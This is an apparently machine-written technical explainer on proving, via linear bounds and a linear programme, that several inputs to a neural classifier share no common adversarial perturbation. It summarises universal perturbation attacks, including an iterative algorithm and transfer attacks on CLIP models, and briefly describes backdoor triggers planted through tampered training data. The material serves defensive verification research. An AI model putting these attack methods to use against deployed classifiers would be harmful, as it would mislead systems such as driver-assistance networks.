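# Certifying with a linear programme that several inputs share no adversarial perturbation

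## What is a common adversarial perturbation, and why can checking each input alone not rule it out?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a neural network misclassify the input. A common adversarial perturbation is a single vector that, when added to each of several inputs, makes the network misclassify all of them. A network can have adversarial perturbations for every input in a set and still have no common one, because a change that causes one input to be misclassified may not do so for another.

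Researchers in neural network verification, the field that proves mathematical statements about trained networks, have a method for proving that no common perturbation exists. The method replaces the network near each input with a simpler linear function and combines these functions in a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly, even with many thousands of variables.

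### Margins and the perturbation ball

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a vector $x$ of pixel values, and computes one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If the correct class is $y$ and $j$ is a wrong class, the margin between them is

$$f_y(x) - f_j(x),$$

the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. A negative margin means that a wrong class has overtaken the right one, so the network misclassifies $x$. The points where the margin is exactly zero form the decision boundary. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, count a tie as correct, while Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, count it as an error. The difference matters only on the boundary itself.

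The attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the input, and a limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the change small. In this literature, $\delta$ must usually lie in the l-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which contains every vector whose coordinates are all between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For images, a radius of 8/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This ball is geometrically a cube, so a few linear inequalities per pixel describe it exactly, which is convenient for linear programming.

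For an input $x_i$, we write $m_i(\delta)$ for the smallest margin of $x_i + \delta$ over all the wrong classes. The network classifies the perturbed input correctly when $m_i(\delta) \ge 0$.

### Universal perturbations

Early attacks computed a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single vector can fool a network on most images. They call a vector universal if it stays within a size limit and changes the network's label on at least a chosen share of images from a distribution. Their algorithm passes repeatedly over a set of training images. Whenever the current vector fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that brings the perturbed image to the decision boundary, adds that change to the vector, and projects the result back to within the size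 limit.

They tried this on six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, allowing each pixel value to move by at most 10 steps. The resulting vectors changed the label on 78% to 94% of the validation images, none of which the algorithm had used. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) later traced the effect to the curvature of the decision boundary. Along certain directions shared by many images, the boundary curves so that a step crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary.

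Newer attacks use a common perturbation against models the attacker has never seen. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied CLIP models, which match images with text and whose image encoders are used in many larger systems. They optimised one perturbation of radius 12/255 against 64 CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others. Averaged over eight datasets, it reduced their accuracy by 75.6% relative to clean images. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used only a public CLIP model and public images to build a targeted perturbation, which pushes images towards a class the attacker picks. It caused 71.1% of CIFAR-10 test images (small pictures in ten classes) to be classified as the chosen class at radius 16/255, and over 96% at radius 32/255.

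### What the proof has to establish

Take $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. The claim is that for every $\delta$ in the ball, the network still classifies at least one of the $n$ perturbed inputs correctly:

$$\text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } m_i(\delta) \ge 0.$$

The surviving input need not be the same one each time. One $\delta$ may spare $x_1$ and another may spare only $x_7$. An equivalent way to write the claim is

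$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{1 \le i \le n} m_i(\delta) \ \ge\ 0,$$

since the maximum over $i$ is the margin of whichever input is best off under that $\delta$.

This guarantee is weak when $n$ is large. For 20 inputs it ensures only one correct answer in 20, compared with one in two for a pair. If two inputs share no adversarial perturbation, no larger set containing both shares one either.

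A more ambitious aim is to bound from below the worst-case accuracy on the batch, which Zeng and colleagues define as the smallest share of the $n$ inputs that the network still gets right under any single $\delta$ in the ball. Ruling out a common perturbation shows only that this share is above zero. Showing that it is at least 60% on a batch of 20 requires showing that no nine of the inputs fail together. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, call the kind of perturbation that must be ruled out k-common, meaning that it makes the network misclassify some set of $k$ inputs from the data.

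A user of the network would most like to know its accuracy over all the inputs it will ever receive, under the worst shared $\delta$. A verifier can process only a finite batch, so establishing this requires a statistical argument as well as the proof. Zeng and colleagues give one that holds with a stated probability.

Suppose a universal perturbation fools a network on 93.7% of images, the highest validation figure in the 2016 experiments. The chance that it fools the network on all 20 images in a randomly drawn batch is $0.937^{20}$, or about 27%. So a batch of 20 may well have no common perturbation even when a universal perturbation fools the network on most images.

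### Why separate checks are not enough

Per-input verification checks each input separately to determine whether any $\delta$ in the ball makes the network misclassify it. This is sometimes enough to rule out a common perturbation. If it proves that even one input withstands every $\delta$, then no single $\delta$ can make the network misclassify the whole set.

Let $A_i$ be the set of all $\delta$ in the ball that make the network misclassify $x_i$. A common perturbation is a point that lies in all the sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$. Per-input verification establishes whether each $A_i$ is empty, but if none of them is, it does not establish whether they all share a point.

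A toy case with two inputs and a single coordinate shows this. Let $\delta$ range from $-1$ to $1$, and let the margins be

$$m_1(\delta) = 0.5 - \delta, \qquad m_2(\delta) = 0.5 + \delta.$$

The network fails on $x_1$ when $\delta$ is above $0.5$ and on $x_2$ when $\delta$ is below $-0.5$, so no single $\delta$ makes it fail on both. Suppose instead that $m_2(\delta)$ is also $0.5 - \delta$. Any $\delta$ above $0.5$ then makes the network fail on both inputs. In both cases, a per-input verifier finds that each input has a lowest margin of $-0.5$, so neither is safe. More computing time would not help, because these answers are already exact. Banerjee and Singh make the same argument for two inputs of a real network, and they note that even verifiers that can settle every question about one input cannot determine whether the two inputs share an adversarial perturbation.

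Per-input verification computes $\max_i \min_\delta m_i(\delta)$, with a separate worst $\delta$ for each input, whereas the claim concerns $\min_\delta \max_i m_i(\delta)$. The first value never exceeds the second, so it is safe to rely on when it is non-negative, but it may be far too pessimistic. In the original toy case, the first is $-0.5$ and the second is $+0.5$. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves a matching order for a network's expected loss. The loss under one universal perturbation is at most the loss when small groups of inputs share a perturbation, which is at most the loss when each input gets its own.

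The effect of this pessimism varies a lot in practice. Banerjee and Singh measured the worst-case accuracy that verifiers could prove on batches of 20 MNIST handwritten digits. For a small network with ordinary training, at radius 0.08 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, per-input verification proved 38.5% on average. The method of Zeng and colleagues, which builds on the same underlying verifier but requires all inputs to share $\delta$, proved 48.0%. This was the largest gain from sharing alone among the 14 combinations of network and radius that Banerjee and Singh tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three combinations showed no gain.

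Having to share one perturbation can restrict the attacker more than the small gains suggest. On one of the networks with no gain, both methods proved 69.0%, and Banerjee and Singh then reached 85.5% with tighter approximations of the network. Loose approximations had therefore hidden most of the benefit on at least that network.

### Which attacker is the realistic one?

An attacker who tailors a perturbation to each input must know the input in advance and run a new optimisation for every one. Mummadi and colleagues note that a universal perturbation avoids both requirements because it works on inputs the attacker has never seen. Their example is a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which in effect adds the same pattern to every frame. They also cite work in which a universal perturbation hid nearby pedestrians from a network that labels each part of a street scene, which could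 mislead an emergency braking system. In *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that read several images together, the attacker cannot control how many perturbed images the model receives or in which order. Backdoor attacks also use a common perturbation. Zeng and colleagues explain that the attacker fixes a trigger beforehand, tampers with the training data so that the network responds to it, and later adds the same trigger to any input.

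Xu and Singh conclude that assuming a separate perturbation for each input is overly conservative in such settings. Training a network to withstand per-input attacks tends to lower its accuracy on clean data. Xu and Singh's training method, which targets only shared perturbations, gave up to 10.3% higher clean accuracy than the standard certified methods.

Attacks on single inputs are still possible and very strong. Someone who uploads their own picture to an online service knows the input and has as much time as they like. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports on eight networks with 91% to 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Several configurations of projected gradient descent, a standard per-input attack that follows the network's gradients, left none of them with more than 0.03% accuracy. Per-input attacks can also work without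 access to the target's internals. In the ImageNet comparison by Xu and Dai's group, the best attack that optimised each image separately, using a stand-in network, succeeded 65.3% of the time on average, close to the 69.7% for the group's universal attack.

So if a set of inputs has no common adversarial perturbation, an attacker who must use one $\delta$ for the whole set cannot make the model misclassify all of them, even if each input is easy to attack alone.

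### The cost of an exact answer

A proof that no common perturbation exists has to cover the whole ball. A failed search is not such a proof, because the ball contains infinitely many candidates and another search method might succeed. New methods keep appearing; *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), for instance, replaces the usual optimisation with an evolutionary search.

For the most common kind of network an exact proof is possible in principle. These networks alternate linear steps with ReLU units, which turn a number $z$ into $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output $v$ of the unit satisfies

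$$v \ge 0,\quad v \ge z,\quad v \le u\,a,\quad v \le z - l\,(1-a),\quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $v = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $v = 0$. The constraints are all linear except the requirement that $a$ be an integer, so the network can be written as a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be integers.

The integer variables make the exact problem slow to solve. Each execution, meaning one run of the network on one perturbed input, needs its own copy of them. The vector $\delta$ is the same in every execution but the starting points $x_i$ differ, so a given ReLU may be on in one execution and off in another. The number of integer variables grows with the number of ReLUs times the number of inputs. A network with 3,000 ReLUs and a batch of 20 inputs may need 60,000 of them, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially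 with that number. Banerjee and Singh judge this infeasible in practice even for small networks. Zeng and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for a single input ($n = 1$), which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

Both groups avoid the explosion by first replacing each execution with a linear lower bound on its margin, but they lose completeness. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can decide every claim, given enough time. The exact encoding is both, apart from rounding errors. A verifier that uses lower bounds is sound, because a margin is non-negative wherever a lower bound on it is. But it is incomplete. When it fails to certify a set of inputs, either a common perturbation exists or the bounds were too loose to rule one out.

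Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the second outcome a false alarm in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Running the real network on the suspected counterexample can expose a false alarm, but this does not yet prove the claim. They describe verification of properties that span several executions as "much underexplored" compared with the single-input kind. Their own tool addresses a related property of pairs of nearby inputs and is still incomplete.

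## How is the network replaced by a linear bound for each input?

The linear lower bounds come from bound-propagation verifiers, programs that carry inequalities through a network layer by layer. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced a very similar system, DeepPoly. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated the procedure for networks of any structure, much as deep-learning software automates the calculation of gradients. Zeng and colleagues compute their bounds with the resulting library, auto_LiRPA.

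Given an input $x_i$, a radius $\varepsilon$ and, in the simplest case, only two classes, such a verifier returns a vector $a_i$ and a number $b_i$ with

$$m_i(\delta) \ \ge\ a_i \cdot \delta + b_i \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

With more than two classes, the method bounds the margin over each wrong class separately, so a batch of 20 images in ten classes yields 180 bounds. Each bound has one coefficient per pixel and a constant, so a bound for an MNIST digit consists of 785 numbers regardless of the network's size.

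### A network small enough to check by hand

Let the input be a pair of numbers $(p, q)$, and let the network compute the score

$$s(p, q) = p + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(q).$$

The network outputs class A when $s$ is at least 0 and class B otherwise. The input $x_1 = (0.2,\, 0)$ has score $0.2$ and belongs to A, and the input $x_2 = (-0.2,\, 0)$ has score $-0.2$ and belongs to B. The radius is $\varepsilon = 1$, and the shared perturbation is $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$.

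The margin of $x_1$ is its score, and the margin of $x_2$ is minus its score:

$$m_1(\delta) = 0.2 + \delta_1 + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_2), \qquad m_2(\delta) = 0.2 - \delta_1 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_2).$$

Each input is easy to attack alone. Adding $\delta = (-0.3,\, 0)$ lowers the score of $x_1$ to $-0.1$, so the network answers B. Adding $\delta = (0.3,\, 0)$ raises the score of $x_2$ to $0.1$, so the network answers A. But the first perturbation lowers the score of $x_2$ to $-0.5$ and the second raises the score of $x_1$ to $0.5$, so neither changes the network's answer on the other input. The two margins add up to $0.4$ for every $\delta$, so they can never both be negative, and no common perturbation exists. In a network of realistic size, nobody can see this from the formula, so a verifier has to prove it from bounds.

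### The range of each unit

Before the verifier can bound a ReLU unit's output, it needs a range $[l, u]$ that contains the unit's input $z$ for every $\delta$ in the ball.

In the first layer this range is exact, because $z$ is still a linear function of $\delta$. The lowest value of $z$ is its unperturbed value minus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the highest is its unperturbed value plus the same amount. In the example the single unit receives $z = \delta_2$, so $l = -1$ and $u = 1$.

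Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, notes that finding the exact ranges in deeper layers is as hard as solving the whole verification problem, so verifiers use ranges that are somewhat too wide. Interval arithmetic, which adds up the lowest and highest values of the units in the previous layer, takes the least computation. CROWN and DeepPoly instead treat each hidden unit as the network's output and apply to it the same backward procedure they later apply to the margin.

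Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. Two inputs $p$ and $q$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$. Each output lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4, although the true maximum is 2. The backward procedure first replaces the outputs with upper bounds that are linear in the inputs, $\tfrac12(p+q)+1$ and $\tfrac12(p-q)+1$. When it adds these bounds, $q$ cancels, so the sum is at most $p+2$, and therefore at most 3.

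Running the backward procedure for every hidden unit takes time that grows as $m^2 n^3$ for a network of $m$ layers with $n$ units each, according to Zhang and colleagues. To save time, auto_LiRPA also offers hybrids, which find the hidden ranges by a faster method and use the backward procedure only for the output. The choice of method can greatly affect how much a verifier proves. Xu and colleagues tested auto_LiRPA on a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with an attacker who may replace one word with a synonym. The network had ordinary training and classified 82.0% of clean sentences correctly. Interval arithmetic alone proved 0.6% of the answers safe, while a hybrid with a backward pass proved 65.0%. On an LSTM, an older kind of language network, no method proved more than 0.6%.

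### Two lines around an undecided ReLU

Once the verifier has a range, there are three cases. If $u \le 0$, the unit always outputs 0. If $l \ge 0$, it always outputs $z$. In both cases the unit is linear throughout the ball and the verifier loses nothing. The remaining case is an undecided unit (the literature says "unstable"), with $l < 0 < u$. Its graph has a bend at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

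$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line of the relaxation joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The graph bends upwards, so it stays below this line between the ends. The exact encoding, which has an integer on-off variable for each unit, gives the same line if that variable may take any value between 0 and 1.

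The lower line passes through the origin with slope $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, $\alpha z$ is at most 0 when $z$ is negative and at most $z$ when $z$ is positive, so the line never exceeds the unit's output. The verifier can therefore choose any slope in this range for each undecided unit. A poor choice loosens the final bound, but the bound remains valid.

Several rules for choosing $\alpha$ exist. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope $u/(u-l)$. CROWN and DeepPoly choose whichever slope gives the smallest area between the two lines over the range. That area is

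$$\tfrac12 (u - l)\,\bigl(\alpha\,|l| + (1-\alpha)\,u\bigr),$$

which changes linearly with $\alpha$, so the minimum lies at one end: $\alpha = 1$ if $u$ is larger than $|l|$, and $\alpha = 0$ if it is smaller. With this rule Zhang and colleagues certified radii that were on average 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, in about twice the computing time.

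The area measures how loosely the lines enclose a single unit, not how tight the final bound will be. In the example, where $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the area is 1 for every $\alpha$. CROWN breaks such a tie in favour of $\alpha = 1$, DeepPoly in favour of $\alpha = 0$, and Fast-Lin's rule gives $\alpha = \tfrac12$. All three choices are correct, but they lead to different bounds.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient steps until the bound for the given input stops improving. A further refinement is to choose the slopes of several executions jointly, which matters particularly for shared perturbations.

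A linear-programming solver can also keep two lower lines for each undecided unit, $0$ and $z$, since both are valid at once. This is impractical with substitution because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a sum of $k$ such units would then have $2^k$ different lower bounds, one for each combination of lines. Keeping a single line need not reduce precision. Xu and colleagues cite a result that, for given ranges, the best slopes yield the same bound as the linear programme with both lines. Tuned slopes can even give a tighter bound than that programme, because they also narrow the ranges in deeper layers.

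### Substituting backwards

The verifier starts at the output with the margin, which is the difference between the two class scores. Both scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the margin is too. Bounding the margin directly gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting.

The verifier then removes the ReLU outputs from the expression. Suppose a unit's output $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ appears with the coefficient $c$. A lower bound on the whole expression needs a lower bound on $c\,v$, and the sign of $c$ determines which line provides it:

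$$c\,v \ \ge\ \begin{cases} c\,\alpha z & \text{if } c \ge 0, \\[4pt] c\,\dfrac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} & \text{if } c < 0. \end{cases}$$

Multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, so the verifier uses the upper line when a coefficient is negative. The expression then contains only the numbers $z$ that enter the layer, each of which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. The verifier substitutes these sums and collects terms to get a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs. It then checks the signs of the new coefficients and repeats the process until only the network's input remains.

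Each replacement is never larger than what it replaces, so the final expression is a lower bound on the margin. Its coefficients are a product of the network's weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of slopes between each adjacent pair. Graphics processors compute such products quickly. Even on a single processor core in 2018, CROWN took about a minute for a network with over 10,000 units, whereas the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours for a network with 300.

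In the example there is one ReLU to remove. It appears in $m_1$ with the coefficient $+\tfrac12$, so the lower line $\alpha\delta_2$ takes its place:

$$m_1(\delta) \ \ge\ 0.2 + \delta_1 + \tfrac12 \alpha\, \delta_2 .$$

In $m_2$ the coefficient is $-\tfrac12$. The upper line for the range $[-1, 1]$ is $\tfrac12(\delta_2 + 1)$, and therefore

$$m_2(\delta) \ \ge\ 0.2 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14(\delta_2 + 1) \ =\ -0.05 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 .$$

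So the same unit gets its lower line in one execution and its upper line in the other. Only the first bound contains $\alpha$, because the upper line has no free slope.

The relaxation makes the second bound loose. At $\delta = 0$ the bound is $-0.05$, although the true margin is $0.2$, so its value there is too low to confirm that the network classifies the unperturbed input correctly. The gap is widest at $\delta_2 = 0$, where the ReLU bends, and is zero at $\delta_2 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = -1$.

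In a deep network many such gaps add up. Roth explains that each unit's range is based on the perturbation that is worst for that unit, although there may be no single perturbation that is worst for every unit in a layer. The verifier also relaxes each undecided unit separately, which does not account for how the outputs within a layer move together. Ranges that are too wide in one layer make the lines looser, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

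### Why the bound stays a function of the perturbation

Per-input verification takes one more step. It reduces the linear function to its smallest value over the ball,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ (a \cdot \delta + b) \ =\ b - \varepsilon \|a\|_1 ,$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The minimum lies at a corner of the cube, where each coordinate of $\delta$ is $\varepsilon$ in size and opposite in sign to its coefficient. If the resulting number is positive, the input is safe from every perturbation in the ball. The reduction is exact for the linear function, so for a single input it loses nothing.

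With several inputs, reducing each bound to its minimum discards the corner where that minimum occurs. With $\alpha = 0$, the first bound in the example has a minimum of $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, at $\delta_1 = -1$, and the second has a minimum of $-0.05 - 1.25 = -1.3$, at $\delta = (1, 1)$. Both numbers are exact, as in the earlier toy case, but they don't show that the attacker would have to move $\delta_1$ in opposite directions to reach them. The functions do show this, because at $\delta = (-1, 0)$, where the first bound is $-0.8$, the second is $+0.95$.

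The same loss occurs within a single execution of the small network of Singh and colleagues. Its two outputs are $r + t + 1$ and $t$, where $r$ and $t$ are outputs of hidden units and $r$ is never negative. The task is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. DeepPoly computes a lower bound of 1 for the first and an upper bound of 2 for the second. Subtracting these bounds shows only that the difference is at least $-1$, so the proof fails. If the verifier subtracts the expressions instead, $t$ cancels and the difference is $r + 1$, which is at least 1. Likewise, a common perturbation $\delta$ can cancel between two expressions only while both still contain it.

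Zeng and colleagues therefore leave out the reduction. Earlier work usually states the bound in terms of the perturbed input, as $\tilde a \cdot (x_i + \delta) + \tilde b$. Zeng and colleagues instead hold $x_i$ constant and vary only $\delta$, which they can do because auto_LiRPA lets users declare any part of the calculation fixed or perturbed. This gives the bound $a_i \cdot \delta + b_i$. For one input the two forms are equivalent, with $a_i = \tilde a$ and $b_i = \tilde a \cdot x_i + \tilde b$. The second form is convenient for a batch because all the bounds are functions of the same $\delta$, so a linear programme can combine them.

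### The ball to which a bound belongs

A bound holds only for the input and the ball for which the verifier computed it. The lower line $\alpha z$ stays below the ReLU for every $z$, but the upper line is valid only between $l$ and $u$. A unit that is always on or always off within the ball may also switch outside it.

The bound on $m_2$ can fail outside the ball of radius 1. For $\delta = (-1, 3)$, the bound gives $-0.05 + 1 - 0.75 = 0.2$, which would mean that the network still classifies $x_2$ correctly. The true margin is $0.2 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.3$, and the network outputs A. Anyone who used the bound at this radius would certify a false claim. The bound on $m_1$ holds for every $\delta$ because it uses only the lower line.

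For a general radius, the second coordinate of $x_2 + \delta$ ranges over $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, and the same derivation gives

$$m_2(\delta) \ \ge\ 0.2 - \tfrac14\varepsilon - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 .$$

Here the radius changes only the constant. In larger networks it also changes the coefficients, because the slopes of the lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so Zhang and colleagues could not solve directly for the largest radius at which an input is provably safe. They use binary search instead, recomputing every range in the network for each candidate radius.

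A bound computed for one ball is also valid on any smaller ball inside it, but it is looser there than it needs to be. For example, the constant in the bound on $m_2$ is $-0.55$ when computed for radius 3, which is $0.5$ lower than the $-0.05$ computed for radius 1.

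## How does one linear programme rule out a common perturbation?

We write $g_i(\delta) = a_i \cdot \delta + b_i$ for the linear lower bound that the verifier has produced for input $x_i$.

A common perturbation $\delta$ makes all $n$ margins negative. Each $g_i$ is at most its margin, so $\delta$ makes every $g_i$ negative too. We can therefore rule out a common perturbation by showing that no $\delta$ in the ball makes all the $g_i$ negative at once. This condition involves only $n$ linear functions on a cube, so a linear programme can decide it. We assume for now that each input has only one wrong class, since several wrong classes require an extension.

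### The programme

Banerjee and Singh use this linear programme:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & t \\ \text{subject to} \quad & -\varepsilon \le \delta_k \le \varepsilon && \text{for every coordinate } k, \\ & L_i^{\top}(x_i + \delta) + \tilde b_i \ \le\ t && \text{for every input } i = 1, \dots, n. \end{aligned}$$

The unknowns are the coordinates of $\delta$ and the number $t$. Everything else is constant, including the unperturbed input $x_i$ and the vector $L_i$ and number $\tilde b_i$ that the verifier supplies. The left side of the last constraint is $g_i(\delta)$, written in terms of the perturbed input.

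The limits on the coordinates keep $\delta$ in the ball. The other constraints force $t$ to be at least as large as every $g_i(\delta)$, so for a given $\delta$ the lowest possible $t$ is the largest $g_i(\delta)$. The solver minimises $t$ over both $\delta$ and $t$, so the optimal value $t^*$ is the lowest that the largest bound can be for any perturbation in the ball.

The robustness proof uses a minimisation to represent the attacker, who succeeds only if a single perturbation makes every input's margin negative.

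The linear programme needs the extra variable $t$ because the largest of several linear functions is not itself linear. Its graph has a crease wherever one function overtakes another. UCLA's *Lecture 2 Piecewise-linear optimization* calls such a function piecewise-linear, and adding $t$ is the usual way to minimise it with a linear programme. The function is also convex, so any local minimum is the lowest value overall. A solver can therefore find the exact minimum for the bounds, whereas a search on the real network may get stuck in a local minimum because the largest of the true margins is generally not convex.

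For 20 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, the programme has 785 unknowns, which are $t$ and the 784 coordinates of $\delta$. It has 20 constraints from the bounds and $2 \times 784 = 1{,}568$ limits on the coordinates, or 1,588 inequalities in total. Another 20 images would add 20 inequalities and no unknowns. The size of the network does not affect these counts, and none of the unknowns has to be an integer, whereas many do in the exact encoding.

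A year earlier, Zeng and colleagues combined bounds of the same kind in a mixed-integer programme that counts how many inputs withstand a perturbation. The counting uses integer variables, but they aren't needed to rule out a perturbation that succeeds on every input.

### The optimal value is a minimum of maxima

Banerjee and Singh first prove that

$$t^* \ =\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{1 \le i \le n}\ g_i(\delta).$$

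Let $v$ be the right-hand side. If a pair $(\delta, t)$ satisfies the constraints, then $t$ is at least as large as every $g_i(\delta)$, so it is at least their maximum, which is at least $v$. The optimal pair satisfies the constraints, so $t^* \ge v$.

For the other direction, some $\delta^*$ in the ball attains the minimum $v$, because the ball is closed and bounded and the largest $g_i(\delta)$ varies continuously with $\delta$. No $g_i(\delta^*)$ exceeds $v$, so the pair $(\delta^*, v)$ satisfies all the constraints. Since $t^*$ is the smallest value of $t$ among all pairs $(\delta, t)$ that satisfy them, $t^* \le v$. Combined with the first direction, this gives $t^* = v$.

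The claim about the network was that the minimum over $\delta$ of the largest *margin* is at least 0. The programme computes this minimum with each margin replaced by its lower bound.

### A non-negative optimal value is a proof

Suppose that $t^* \ge 0$, and take any $\delta$ in the ball. The largest of the $g_i(\delta)$ is at least $t^*$, so there is some input $i$ with $g_i(\delta) \ge 0$. For that input,

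$$m_i(\delta) \ \ge\ g_i(\delta) \ \ge\ 0,$$

and the network classifies $x_i + \delta$ correctly. The argument works for every $\delta$ in the ball, so no common perturbation exists. This makes the test sound.

For each $\delta$, the proof needs only one input to stay correctly classified. Requiring every $g_i$ to be non-negative for every $\delta$ would prove each input safe by itself. That is impossible when every input has adversarial perturbations of its own, which is exactly when the programme is useful.

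If a tie counts as an error, as it does for Zeng and colleagues, the same proof needs $t^* > 0$.

The solver also has to reach the minimum, $t^*$. If it stops early, it returns a permitted $t$ that may lie above $t^*$, so a positive $t$ doesn't prove that $t^*$ is positive. The dual form of the programme avoids this problem because every value it produces is at most $t^*$.

### The test loses nothing that the bounds contain

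The programme might conceivably fail on a set of inputs for which a cleverer use of the same bounds would succeed. Banerjee and Singh prove that this cannot happen:

$$t^* \ge 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } g_i(\delta) \ge 0 .$$

The soundness proof already shows that the statement on the left implies the one on the right. For the converse, suppose that $t^* < 0$. At the minimiser $\delta^*$, the largest $g_i(\delta^*)$ equals $t^*$, so every $g_i(\delta^*)$ is negative and the statement on the right is false.

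When $t^*$ is negative, no argument that relies only on the verifier's inequalities $m_i(\delta) \ge g_i(\delta)$ can prove that no common perturbation exists. Margins exactly equal to the $g_i$ would satisfy all of these inequalities, and with those margins $\delta^*$ would be a common perturbation. A proof would need tighter bounds or some further fact about the network.

The result is exact only relative to fixed bounds. The programme can fail even when no common perturbation exists, as in the worked example below, where the network has none but $t^*$ is negative. In the text before the proof, Banerjee and Singh describe the result more broadly, as if the programme always succeeded in such cases, but the theorem does not establish this.

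The equivalence also has a geometric interpretation. Each inequality $g_i(\delta) < 0$ selects the part of the cube on one side of a hyperplane. This region contains the set $A_i$ of perturbations that fool the network on $x_i$, and usually some harmless perturbations too. The programme determines whether the $n$ regions have a point in common. If they don't, neither do the sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$.

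### Why the programme is never worse than separate checks

Per-input verification rules out a common perturbation if at least one of the $n$ separate minima, $b_i - \varepsilon \|a_i\|_1$, is non-negative. To compare this with the programme, take any $\delta$ in the ball and any input $i$. Then

$$\max_{1 \le j \le n} g_j(\delta) \ \ge\ g_i(\delta) \ \ge\ b_i - \varepsilon \|a_i\|_1 .$$

The left side does not depend on $i$, and the right side does not depend on $\delta$. Minimising the left over $\delta$ and maximising the right over $i$ gives

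$$t^* \ \ge\ \max_{1 \le i \le n} \bigl( b_i - \varepsilon \|a_i\|_1 \bigr).$$

So the programme succeeds whenever per-input verification with the same bounds does. A verifier can compute the $n$ minima first, which takes little time, and solve the programme only if all of them are negative. Banerjee and Singh prove that the inequality still holds when the slopes are optimised separately for each method.

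The advantage comes entirely from the shared $\delta$. If each constraint had its own vector $\delta_i$ instead, the solver could lower each bound without affecting the others, and the optimal value would be exactly the best per-input bound. For the 20 MNIST images, this version would have 15,681 unknowns and prove less.

How much the programme gains depends on how far the attacks on different inputs conflict. It gains nothing if some $\delta$ minimises the bound of the most robust input and also keeps every other bound at or below that minimum. Banerjee and Singh give the opposite case with two bounds: $a \cdot \delta$ and $-a \cdot \delta$. Each can fall to $-\varepsilon \|a\|_1$ when minimised separately, but one is positive whenever the other is negative, so $t^* = 0$.

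Most pairs lie between these extremes, and an average gives a quick estimate for them. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so for any two inputs $i$ and $j$ in the set,

$$t^* \ \ge\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \tfrac12 \bigl( g_i(\delta) + g_j(\delta) \bigr) \ =\ \tfrac12 (b_i + b_j) - \tfrac12 \varepsilon \,\|a_i + a_j\|_1 .$$

When the two bounds have coefficients of opposite sign for the same pixel, the coefficients partly cancel in $a_i + a_j$, and the penalty shrinks. Banerjee and Singh show that the programme is strictly better than per-input verification if the input with the best per-input bound has a partner for which this expression exceeds that bound. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an unequal weighting or a combination of more than two inputs may work even if no equally weighted pair does.

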